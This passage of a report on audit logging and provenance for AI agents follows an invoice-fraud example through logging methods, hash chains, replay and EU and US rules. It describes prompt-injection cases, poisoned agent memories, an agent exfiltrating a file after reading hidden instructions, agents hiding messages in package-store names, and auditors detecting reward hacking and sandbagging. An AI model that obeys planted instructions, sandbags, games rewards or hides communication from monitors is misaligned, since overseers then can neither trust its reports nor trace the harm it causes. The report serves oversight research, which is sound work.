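*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of training in which penalties select for some behaviours over others. On tasks that a system isn't confident it can solve, a penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating whenever concealment lowers net reward by less than the penalty would and concealed cheating yields a higher net reward than honest work. Both models assume that behaviour follows these incentives, so their agreement makes the mechanism more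 plausible but isn't independent evidence of how often it occurs.

### Whether anyone reads the log in time

A sceptic could argue that most successful attacks don't need a gap in the log, because nobody reads logs until the damage is done. In Zychlinski's test, the key was exposed as soon as the agent sent it, and a perfect copy of the false page in the log would not have undone that. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitoring software on the July tests. It is unclear how many attacks fit this description, partly because the tests of cloaking and changing pages measured whether agents acted wrongly, not whether a person reading the log would have noticed.

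Reading everything is difficult. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR's team began with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute for its AI analysis and eventually needed 400 million. They also tested several models as auditors on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

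Those rates are less useful when misconduct is rare. Suppose a firm has 10,000 sessions, 2% of which contain serious misconduct, and its auditor matches the rates found for sandbagging. It would flag 160 of the 200 bad sessions and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so only about a quarter of its 650 alarms would be real. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) shows in another economic model that extra AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence if the alarms need human review and there are too few reviewers.

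The objection is therefore strong for attacks that finish in seconds, where a firm gains more from limiting what its agents can do than from better logs. But reading logs faster doesn't make up for missing content. An automatic monitor that receives only an address and the word "success" can't detect that the page was false.

The objection is weaker for poisoned memories and altered tools, which can go on influencing agents for weeks. In those cases the firm has time to read the log, and it needs to know where the false text came from to repair the damage. If it recovers the €18,400 but can't trace which stored notes came from the attacker, those notes stay in memory, and the next agent to retrieve them may pay account 2207 again.

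## Trials of methods for closing the gap

To find the attacker's notes, the firm would need the text of Harlow's page as the agent received it, and a link from that text to every note derived from it. Engineers have built tools that save or reconstruct such evidence. Most trials so far have been small, and developers usually tested their own tools.

### Saving the exact text

The most direct remedy for influences that are named in the log but not preserved is a snapshot, which is a copy of the context window at one step or of a page as the agent received it. The harness stores each piece of text outside the log and puts a hash of it in the log. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes.

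Consecutive context windows are mostly identical, so storing each piece only once saves a lot of space. For example, if a run has 40 steps, starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each later step, 40 full copies would contain 1.96 million tokens. The last context window has only 88,000 and includes everything in the earlier ones, so the firm can store that text once and rebuild the context window at any step from an ordered list of hashes.

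In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia of Google tested a recorder that works along these lines. It writes an entry whenever content moves, for example from a web page into the context window or from there into memory. Each entry contains hashes of the input and output, with labels for source and trust. Entries averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand entries needs about half a megabyte, plus the stored text. Screenshots for the same run would take hundreds of megabytes or more, and nobody can retake them once the screen has changed.

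Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and left another 120 clean. There were six kinds of fault, such as a rule lost in compaction or an approval used twice.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Their full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

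When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between inputs and outputs from their own records, the last figure fell to 48.3%. Saved text is therefore much more useful when the log also shows where each piece went. But the recorder had fields designed for all six kinds of fault, so the test doesn't show how it would perform on faults its designers hadn't anticipated. They acknowledge that an attacker could still steer an agent onto a side channel that nobody logs.

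An exact copy of the context window can still omit something that affected the action, such as calculations the server stored from earlier text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on seven families of open models in which an agent abandoned a line of work and the harness removed its text, but the server kept the calculations made from that text. The stored calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding them from the current text corrected all 25.

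Privacy is a harder problem than storage. The payables agent's context window contains bank details and colleagues' remarks, all of which a full archive would keep. A plain hash hides text only if the text is hard to guess. Someone who knows the format of an account number can hash every possible number until one matches. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and for full text they suggest a restricted or encrypted store. They also say that once text has entered an agent's memory, a firm must keep that text for as long as the memory lasts. This is hard to reconcile with keeping as little personal data as possible. Nian and colleagues say they have not established which privacy protections would leave enough evidence for an audit.

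### A gate in front of every tool call

Snapshots preserve what the agent read, but an auditor also needs to know what the agent did and whether that was allowed. Nian and colleagues divide the requirements for an audit into five dimensions, and the invoice log only partly meets them.

| Dimension | What an auditor must be able to establish | The invoice log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it | Has the amount and the account's last digits |
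| Lifecycle coverage | The surrounding retries, approvals and handovers | Has no entries for these |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with each rule | Cannot settle the rule on phone calls |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the action back to whoever started it | Names the accounts office but not the clerk |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone altered the record | Has no protection |

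They argue that an audit needs all five and that no single method provides them all. They therefore present three trials, carried out before deployment, during runs and afterwards.

A pre-deployment scanner checked the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and returned 617 security findings. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These findings are only indirect evidence about logging, and some may be false positives. A later version of the scanner returned 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. An automatic check classed 615 of them as probable false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

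The trial conducted during agent runs tested Aegis, a gate between the model and its tools. When the model requests a tool call, Aegis scans the arguments for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the arguments, the decision and any output. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers assembled and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to reply.

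The delay is the most reliable of these figures. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. An attacker who knows the rules will also look for calls they don't cover. At 10,000 calls a day, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would produce 120 needless interruptions.

If every tool is behind the gate, the firm has complete mediation for tool calls, which closes the gap for missing actions and approvals. The gate would have recorded the full payment to account 2207 and could have held it until someone phoned Harlow. But it receives a call only after the model has chosen it, so its record would not show whether the web page, the remembered note or something else led to the choice. The gate would also have missed the clerk's remark, which went into the context window without passing through a tool. Similarly, Nian and colleagues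 note that Aegis identifies the component that made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

### Recording from the operating system

One tool call can also set off many actions. If an agent runs a script, the gate records the command, but the script may then open dozens of files and contact other servers. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a finer-grained gate for programming agents. The gate intercepts network requests and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file) while a tool runs. It allows or denies each one based on the tool's description and the model reply that led to the tool call.

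Researchers were recording at this level long before agents existed. Whole-system provenance comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files and network connections. LPM and CamFlow are two such systems for Linux. Pasquier, Han and colleagues (2017) explained in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* that earlier systems had not caught on because they slowed the computer too much, required outdated kernels, generated too much data or worked on only one system. The team designed CamFlow to address these problems, partly by letting users choose what to record.

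Recording in the kernel comes close to complete mediation for files and connections on one machine, but it doesn't capture what the data means. In the invoice run, it might show that the payables program received 14 kilobytes from one server and later sent 300 bytes to another. The program had also read the invoice and the payment tracker, so recording cautiously would mean linking everything it had received or read to the payment, which is the over-marking problem again.

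Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tried to restore some of the meaning by combining kernel records with the text that passes between an agent and its model. Their program reads this text inside the agent's own computer, at the point where the encryption library encrypts or decrypts it. It then matches each model reply to later system events in three ways:

- whether the process that acted descends from the agent's process
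- whether the event came within a short window after the reply, between 100 and 500 milliseconds
- whether a file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in the event

In one demonstration of AgentSight, a programming agent followed a link in a project's documentation to a page with hidden instructions and sent a system file containing account information to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. On three programming tasks, recording added an average of 2.9% to the running time. The demonstrations show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it raises false alarms or misses attacks.

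The captured text is the most useful part for provenance. It would include the clerk's remark, even though nobody wrote logging code for the side panel, because the harness had to send the remark to the model. This closes the gap for anything that enters the context window by an unlogged route, if the tool can attach to the agent's encryption library. It doesn't help with training or with calculations left on a provider's server.

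Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that their three signals definitively establish causal relationships. A command that closely follows a reply and repeats a file name from it very probably came from that reply, but the match doesn't show which part of the prompt produced the reply, and the second model's explanation is only a judgement about that.

### Hash chains and the event nobody entered

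A firm that saves all this evidence also has to show that nobody changed it. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the one before:

*hash(i) = H(hash(i − 1), i, entry i)*

where *H* is the hash function and *i* the entry's number. The table shows a chain with three entries from the invoice run and shortened, invented hashes.

| Number | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
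| 1 | Read invoice 4471 | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Fetch Harlow's payment page | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Send €18,400 to account 2207 | 7c02 | e9b3 |

If someone later edits entry 2, its hash no longer comes out as 7c02. If they replace that hash as well, it no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 leaves a gap in the numbering.

The harness never made an entry for the clerk's remark, so the entries still run from 1 to 3 without a gap. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find every hash correct. This proves that the three entries are unchanged, but it doesn't reveal that a fourth is missing.

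A chain alone also doesn't stop someone with full access from replacing the whole log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, recommends copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), on robots controlled by language models, adds that the longer the time between copies, the more recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. A robot doing dangerous work might need its latest hash copied after every privileged action.

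Hash chains can also reduce the conflict with privacy. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the content, not the encrypted content, so the firm can erase a customer's details after the retention period and the chain still verifies. The log then proves that a decision took place and what it was, but engineers can no longer replay it.

### Identifying authors from the text alone

Sometimes the logs are gone and only the agents' output survives, for instance because someone pasted it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a method for this case called implicit execution tracing. (Their group overlaps with the one that tested Aegis.) Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words while it writes. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text and computes, for each agent *a*, the average match

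*f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x(t, a) + x(t + 1, a) + … + x(t + w − 1, a)]*

where *w* is the number of tokens in the window, *t* its first token, and *x(j, a)* measures how well token *j* fits agent *a*'s key. A lasting change in the best-matching agent marks the point where another agent took over.

With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. Language models that guessed which agent wrote what from the text got less than a third right. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to use a key for each agent, reached 74% to 84%, so embedding any signal at all provides much of the benefit.

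Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. The researchers tried three ways of analysing transcripts of failed runs, with and without the agents' names.

| | Names present | Names removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without tracing | 35–54% correct | 0–4% correct |
| With tracing | 33–54% correct | 22–24% correct |

Tracing therefore recovers some lost evidence, but an auditor who relied on it would blame the wrong agent about three times in four. It also requires every agent's operator to cooperate in advance. Heavy rewording weakens the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test the method against attempts to remove or forge that signal. Tracing would be almost useless for the invoice payment, since an amount and an account number are too short to carry much signal. At best, it shows which agent wrote a text, but not what that agent had read.

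### Records that list missing evidence

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software for running agents whose log shows explicitly when some kinds of evidence are missing. (This is a third Zhang, unrelated to the studies of failed fetches and coding sessions.)

Before an agent sends a payment order, the software records the intended action. It later marks the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. If the computer crashes after sending the order but before receiving the bank's reply, the outcome stays unknown and the software does not automatically resend the order. The firm then knows it must check with the bank.

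For each model call, the software also lists which stored items it included in the context and which it left out. It gives the reason, such as a token limit, and notes whether it shortened an item. This narrows the gap left by compaction, because the log contains evidence about text the model did not receive.

Each type of action has a list of required evidence, and a query returns whatever is missing. Zhang makes no claim about what caused the model's choices. The links show only how the records relate to one another, and a complete set doesn't mean that the action was safe or that nobody altered the database.

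In 33 scripted tasks with 119 actions, every action had a matching audit record. Three simpler systems scored zero, but they lacked the recording component, so the comparison adds little. A more important limit is that the software can report evidence as missing only if a designer listed it beforehand. Nobody would have listed a remark in a side panel, so a query about the payment to Harlow could omit the remark and still report the record as complete.

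### Replay and why reruns diverge

Replay can supply the links that stored text lacks, but it works only if engineers can recreate the original conditions. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose organising an agent's work so that this is easier. They divide it into steps, each of which may read only the inputs it has declared, and call the resulting graph execution lineage. Every step has an identity:

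*identity = H(the step's specification, its inputs, the identities of the steps it depends on)*

If a step's identity is unchanged, the software restores the saved output. Otherwise it reruns that step and everything that depends on it.

Rosen and Rosen tested their system on a policy memo about expanding remote healthcare, with three runs per condition. When they changed unrelated material on staff recruitment, their system left the memo untouched every time. An ordinary agent rewrote it every time and brought in the recruitment material in two of the three runs. When they changed the criteria behind the recommendation, every system updated the memo correctly, but only theirs kept the intermediate documents consistent with it. Their system took 74 seconds, compared with 39 for the ordinary agent.

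The first result follows almost directly from the design, since restoring a saved file is bound to preserve it. Unlike counterfactual replay, restoring an output reveals nothing new about influence. The graph helps provenance mainly by shortening the list of candidate inputs. If a step could read only three inputs, engineers have three to test instead of forty, provided the graph is correct. If the clerk's remark reached a step without being declared, the step's identity would be the same with or without it, and the software could reuse an output that the remark had shaped.

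In a counterfactual replay, the rerun can differ from the original in more than the input that the engineers removed.

| What differs in the rerun | What the engineers need |
| --- | --- |
| The random choice of words | Many reruns, so that they can compare rates |
| The model's version | Continued access to the original |
| Results from tools and web pages | Saved results to use in place of live ones |
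| Calculations left on the server | A rebuilt or restored copy |
| Other requests in the batch | Routines whose results don't depend on the batch |

Saved results help only while the rerun makes the same requests as the original run. If the engineers remove Harlow's page, the agent may consult a bank directory that it never opened in the original run, and the log will have no result for that request. The engineers can query the live directory, which may have changed, or invent a plausible answer. Either choice adds an assumption to the estimate, and the assumptions accumulate as the rerun moves further from the original.

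### Planting known influences

None of these trials measured what share of the influences on an agent in ordinary use appears in its log. A firm could estimate part of this by planting its own influences. Suppose the payables firm's engineers write harmless instructions, such as a request to give an invoice a blue label. They place the instructions in four channels, run the agent with and without each instruction, and keep 200 that reliably change the label. A colleague who doesn't know where the instructions are then searches the log for the source of each change and finds 188 of the 200.

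The estimated coverage is 188 ÷ 200 = 94%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* trials, the Wilson interval, is

*[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*, with *z* = 1.96,

which gives 89.8% to 96.5%. The engineers should also calculate it for each channel, because a good average can hide a bad one.

| Channel | Planted | Found | Coverage | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
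| Web pages | 50 | 50 | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Tool descriptions | 50 | 50 | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Notes in memory | 50 | 49 | 98% | 89.5–99.6% |
| Comments in shared files | 50 | 39 | 78% | 64.8–87.2% |

Almost all the omissions are in shared files, so the engineers know what to repair. They can repeat a test like this after every software update, and it would catch disappearing entries like those Datadog found in Copilot Studio.

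It can't measure coverage of channels that the engineers did not think of. Let *u* be the share of all influences that arrive through untested channels, and *c* the log's coverage of those. If the planted instructions are typical of the other channels, then

*total coverage = (1 − u) × 0.94 + u × c*

If 30% of influences come through untested channels and the log contains none of them, total coverage is only 66%. The test gives no information about *u* or *c*. Planting 20,000 instructions would narrow the interval around 94% to about a third of a percentage point either way, but total coverage would be just as uncertain. The untested channels are also likely to be the worst logged, since engineers who forgot to log the side panel will probably forget to plant instructions there. At OpenAI, a tester would have had to anticipate that agents could leave messages in the directory names of a package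 store.

### Reconciling logs and removing channels

Comparing two logs that different systems produced can reveal real events that nobody planted. Suppose the harness recorded 450 page fetches in a month and the firm's network gateway recorded 480, with 432 in both. The firm immediately learns of 48 fetches that the harness missed. If the two systems miss events independently, it can also estimate the total:

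*450 × 480 ÷ 432 = 500*

The two logs together contain 498 different fetches, so about two are missing from both. This estimate will be too low if both logs miss the same kinds of events. Neither would contain the clerk's remark, for example, because it was not a page fetch.

*AGATE* (2026), which describes a security gate for agents, reports a small reconciliation that matched 37 tool calls from 37 real runs to records in an independent audit. The reconciliation covered only the paths the audit monitored. METR's investigation better demonstrates the value of reconciliation, because matching board messages to transcripts revealed how much the first set of transcripts left out.

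A firm can also remove a channel instead of logging it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a design that converts messages between agents into a fixed, structured format, which strips out manipulative wording. In hundreds of simulated attacks, the design substantially reduced the attacks' success rate without harming the agents' work. The payables firm could delete the side panel and let clerks change the rule about phone calls only through a form that the harness logs.

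Unlike planting and reconciliation, removal can deal with channels that nobody has identified, if the firm blocks all connections by default and permits only a few. But every permitted connection can carry more than its designers intended, as OpenAI's package store did. Each restriction also makes an agent less useful, and a firm that buys its model from a developer can't remove the influence of training.

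## What standards and laws require of agent records

When a firm can't log every influence on its agents, laws and technical standards partly determine what it logs. They can require records of events (the agent sent a payment), inputs (the text it had read) or causes (what led it to pay). Most require records of events. Where they mention causes, they usually refer to the link between an AI system and a harm, which is easier to establish than the link between an input and an action.

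### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs only for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The payables agent would probably fall outside both groups. But if the manufacturing firm also bought an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would normally count as high-risk. The Act would then place duties on both the company that developed the agent (the *provider*) and the firm using it (the *deployer*).

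*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match, but need not include the input data from searches that found nothing. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the log may therefore lack the picture an investigator would need.

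For other systems, the provider must decide which events are relevant. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. For the first purpose, the institute suggests identifying the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and tracing a model back to its training data. This reading is sensible because tool names alone rarely reveal a risk, but a provider could argue that a list of tool calls and errors is enough.

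Providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the same rule for deployers. Both rules apply only to logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can override the six-month minimum.

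Retaining a log does not add information that the system never recorded. If the screening agent reads an applicant's website and the system logs only the address, the provider and the firm can satisfy the retention rules by keeping that address for six months. After six months, both companies may lawfully delete the entry that shows where a note came from, even if the note is still in the agent's memory.

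### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards meant to show providers how to comply. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

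The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but two other provisions limit how far those articles apply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If the provider first sells the screening agent in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly, it may never have to add the logging. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can also limit requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

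### Causes in incident reports

The Act's rules on serious incidents come closest to requiring evidence of causes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later. The European Commission (2025) also wrote in draft guidance on the article that the incident or malfunction must be a cause, or likely cause, of the harm.

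This causal link is much easier to show than the ones provenance logs tend to miss. If these rules covered the invoice payment, line 6 of the log would nearly be enough to show it, because that line records that the agent sent the money. The provider could report the payment without knowing whether Harlow's page, the remembered note or the clerk's remark had led to it.

The provider would need to know that to fix the problem, and Article 73 also requires it to investigate and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, this rule protects only some of the evidence, because a supplier can change its website and the harness can compact a long history without anyone investigating or altering the system.

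Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them don't apply before then.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, an EU body that directly supervises some AI systems, can also fine companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that relied on a log like the payables agent's to answer the Office could unknowingly omit the clerk's remark. The provision doesn't specify how complete an account of an agent's behaviour has to be.

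### State laws in the United States

Three American state laws regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty with a 72-hour deadline.

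These are duties to report events. A developer can meet them without recording what its agents read or explaining why they acted. An explanation would be difficult to produce by the deadlines anyway; OpenAI and METR published their accounts of the July 2026 incident more than six weeks after the break-in.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could examine how a developer keeps its logs and recommend better logs, but the audit would not provide a record of any particular run.

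### Internet drafts on agent records

Technical standards can be more specific than laws about the fields in a log. Two relevant proposals are drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Such drafts are works in progress and expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that users' software, agents and outside services each record their own part of an interaction. They define four types of record:

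- *interaction records*, for prompts, replies and approvals
- *action records*, for events such as a payment, made where the action took effect
- *delegation records*, for authority that one party passes to another
- *authorization transition records*, for changes in what an agent may do

Shared identifiers connect the records. In the invoice example, the request from the accounts office would produce an interaction record, and so would the clerk's remark if the side panel followed the design. The bank would keep its own record of the payment, so the firm would not have to rely on the agent's record.

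An auditor would then have the remark but might still not connect it to the payment. In the draft's examples, each record refers to one earlier event as its parent, the one that "motivated" the action. The payment's record could refer to the original request or the clerk's remark, but not both. Whoever writes the record has to decide which event was the motive, and the draft includes no test of that choice. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators in every role working together to deceive an auditor.

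Under Rampalli's draft, the record of an action can also include a reference to the state of the agent's memory and a statement that no *quarantined* notes, those from sources the system doesn't trust, influenced the decision. Rampalli warns that a reference proves nothing until someone checks it. An auditor with access to the memory records can check the statement by confirming that none of the notes that influenced the decision were in quarantine.

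That check works only if the auditor can tell which notes influenced the decision. A cautious auditor could check every note the agent retrieved, but a quarantined note that had no effect would then count against the agent. The draft also makes the memory reference optional, so a record can comply without one.

### Other technical standards

The OpenTelemetry conventions are closer to what engineers use now, and they leave out message content by default. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI in an organisation, calls for event logs at least while a system is in use but lets the organisation choose what they contain. ISO/IEC 24970, a more specific standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and recommends documentation and monitoring without prescribing log fields.

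The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Events | Inputs | Causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Specified only for biometric matches | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Little effect before December 2027 | Serious incidents | Not specified | Link between system and harm |
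| SB 53 and RAISE Act | In force; starts in January 2027 | Serious incidents | Not specified | Not specified |
| SB 315 audits | Start in 2028 | Not a log requirement | Not a log requirement | Not a log requirement |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Draft with an expiry date of 19 November 2026 | Included | Prompts, and tool results by hash | One stated parent event |
| Rampalli | Draft until 6 January 2027 | Included through a related draft | Optional reference to memory | Producer's statement, open to checking |
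| OpenTelemetry | In development | Included | Optional | Not included |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published | Included | Organisation decides | Not specified |

### Missing tests for complete provenance

A regulator that wanted to require a complete provenance record would struggle to find a test for one. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and catalogued benchmarks and datasets for agents in 25 entries. Some test whether sources support an answer, and others test whether an agent uses tools safely or whether the error in a failed run can be located. None evaluates the whole provenance chain. A vendor could therefore do well on several of these tests without showing that its log connects a web page to a note in the agent's memory and then to a payment.

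The survey also found a lack of reported tamper-evident traces. This matters more to a regulator than to an engineer debugging their own agent, because the regulator has to rely on a log that the company under investigation produced and stored.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits to these findings. They started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so they may have missed relevant research. They also rated the benchmarks without an independent second rater. Seventeen of the 71 works were preprints without peer review, concentrated in areas such as monitoring and runtime enforcement, where the survey found some of its clearest gaps. A system might have protections that its published description doesn't mention. At least one published design, *aiAuthZ*, uses a hash chain, so the survey is better evidence that such protection was uncommon than that nobody had built it.

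### Provenance as the basis of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that laws and standards can't assign responsibility for agents without much better records. (This is a different Hu from the one who studied agents that applied other users' preferences.) Components that each passed their own safety review can still cause harm when they work together, they write, and without a record of how the harm came about, each company involved can blame another. They call explicit provenance "the only viable basis" for responsibility that people can calculate and act on.

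Their measure of a party's causal contribution has the same form as the influence of an input. It is

*κ(p) = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | what happened without p's decisions)*

where *p* is a company or person that built, supplied or ran part of the system. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it couldn't. Any responsibility left over is the *institutional remainder*:

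*remainder = 1 − the sum of the parties' shares*

Standards bodies, certifiers and other institutions bear the remaining responsibility if they had the power and the means to close the gap but failed to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that account 2207 belonged to a thief and the €18,400 is gone. The firm had let its agent pay new accounts without a phone check, and its share is 0.5. The agent's developer had not tested it against false payment pages, and its share is 0.2. Both could have foreseen the theft. The remaining 0.3 goes to a body that certified the agent without checking for this weakness. If the three divided the loss in the same proportions, the firm would pay €9,200, the developer €3,680 and the certifying body €5,520.

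| Party | Share | Part of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm | 0.5 | €9,200 |
| The agent's developer | 0.2 | €3,680 |
| The certifying body | 0.3 | €5,520 |

The thief is not in the table because the scheme divides responsibility only among the parties that built, supplied or ran the system, and the institutions around them.

Hu and colleagues' conditions don't determine these numbers, because shares of 0.25 and 0.10 with a remainder of 0.65 keep the same proportion between the parties and also add up to 1. Someone has to decide how much of the total goes to the parties before the formula can divide that amount among them. The definition also doesn't specify who bears the remainder if the certifier had no power to act or no certifier existed.

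Redundant causes are as much of a problem here as in counterfactual replay. If two software suppliers each told the agent to skip phone checks, and either instruction alone would have been enough, each supplier has a contribution of zero and no share of the responsibility. Hu and colleagues' rule to stop parties from escaping responsibility applies only to parties whose contribution is above zero.

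Gaps in the log also affect the remainder. If an unlogged message from a third supplier had contributed to the theft, that supplier's share would be included in the 0.3 that the certifier bears. A company that expects to benefit from this has a reason to log less. Hu and colleagues partly address the problem by judging foreseeability by what a reasonably informed party should have known, so a company can't use its own poor documentation to claim ignorance. That standard doesn't help an investigator who can't show that the company contributed at all.

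### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues ran preliminary experiments to show that causal contribution can be estimated while an agent is running. They trained monitors on agent logs from four benchmarks to predict which runs were about to fail. The monitors substantially outperformed both random guessing and a language model without special training.

In one example from a web-browsing benchmark, an agent typed a poorly chosen search query, and the estimated risk of failure after such a query was 0.51. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the responsibility to the search tool's developer for not specifying the tool's limits. But the developer's contribution would be the difference between that risk and the risk with a better tool, which the experiment did not measure. The monitors could help stop a run before it causes damage, but they are weak evidence about who caused a failure.

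Wang and colleagues' classification supports this reading, since it counts any claim about which agent or step was responsible for an outcome as inferred.

### Control and foreseeability

EU law already bases some duties on a firm's control over an agent and what the firm has reason to know, whatever caused a particular decision. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the firm that uses the screening agent must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the agent. The firm must also suspend the agent if it has reason to believe that normal use may present a risk.

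Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for that purpose. The provider also breaks it if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A regulator can establish this by testing the system, without a log of anyone's use, so provenance is not always necessary for responsibility.

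Hu and colleagues could reply that the ban covers a simpler case, where one provider controls the system and a regulator can reproduce the result. The stolen payment involved several companies and a web page that may have changed since. Foreseeability can show that the firm should have expected false bank details, but not how much of the loss the developer should cover.

That reply is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than theirs. A court could hold the firm liable for the whole loss because it controlled the agent and could have required a phone check. The firm could then try to recover part of the money from the developer, and provenance would matter a great deal in that dispute. Records are therefore more important for dividing responsibility than for showing that someone is responsible.

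### Limits on authority

A firm can also restrict what its agents may do, so that it relies less on finding out what influenced them. In the FIDES tests, policies stopped every attack without identifying its source, which is good evidence for this approach. If the payables agent had needed a manager's approval to pay a new account, Harlow's page alone could not have caused the loss.

An auditor still needs records to confirm that a limit was in force. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that an agent's authority can change during a run, when people approve actions or when permissions expire. Their authorization records would let an auditor reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at 09:00:30, when it sent the money.

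The agent can also make bad decisions within the limits on its authority, and a manager who has seen the same false page might approve the payment anyway. The firm would then still need provenance to repair the damage, as it would with poisoned memories.

### Privacy and cost

Fuller logs also contain more information about people. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that audit records can reveal a user's intentions, confidential business information and the data an agent handled. Even without the text, shared identifiers can show which organisations took part in a piece of work and roughly how large it was. If the payables agent passed the same identifier to every supplier on one order, suppliers that compared their records could work out who else was involved.

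They suggest several remedies:

- keep prompts and tool results in a restricted store and put only their hashes in shared records
- encrypt sensitive fields so that only a particular auditor can read them
- use a different identifier for each service
- replace the list of earlier participants with an opaque code when a record leaves the organisation

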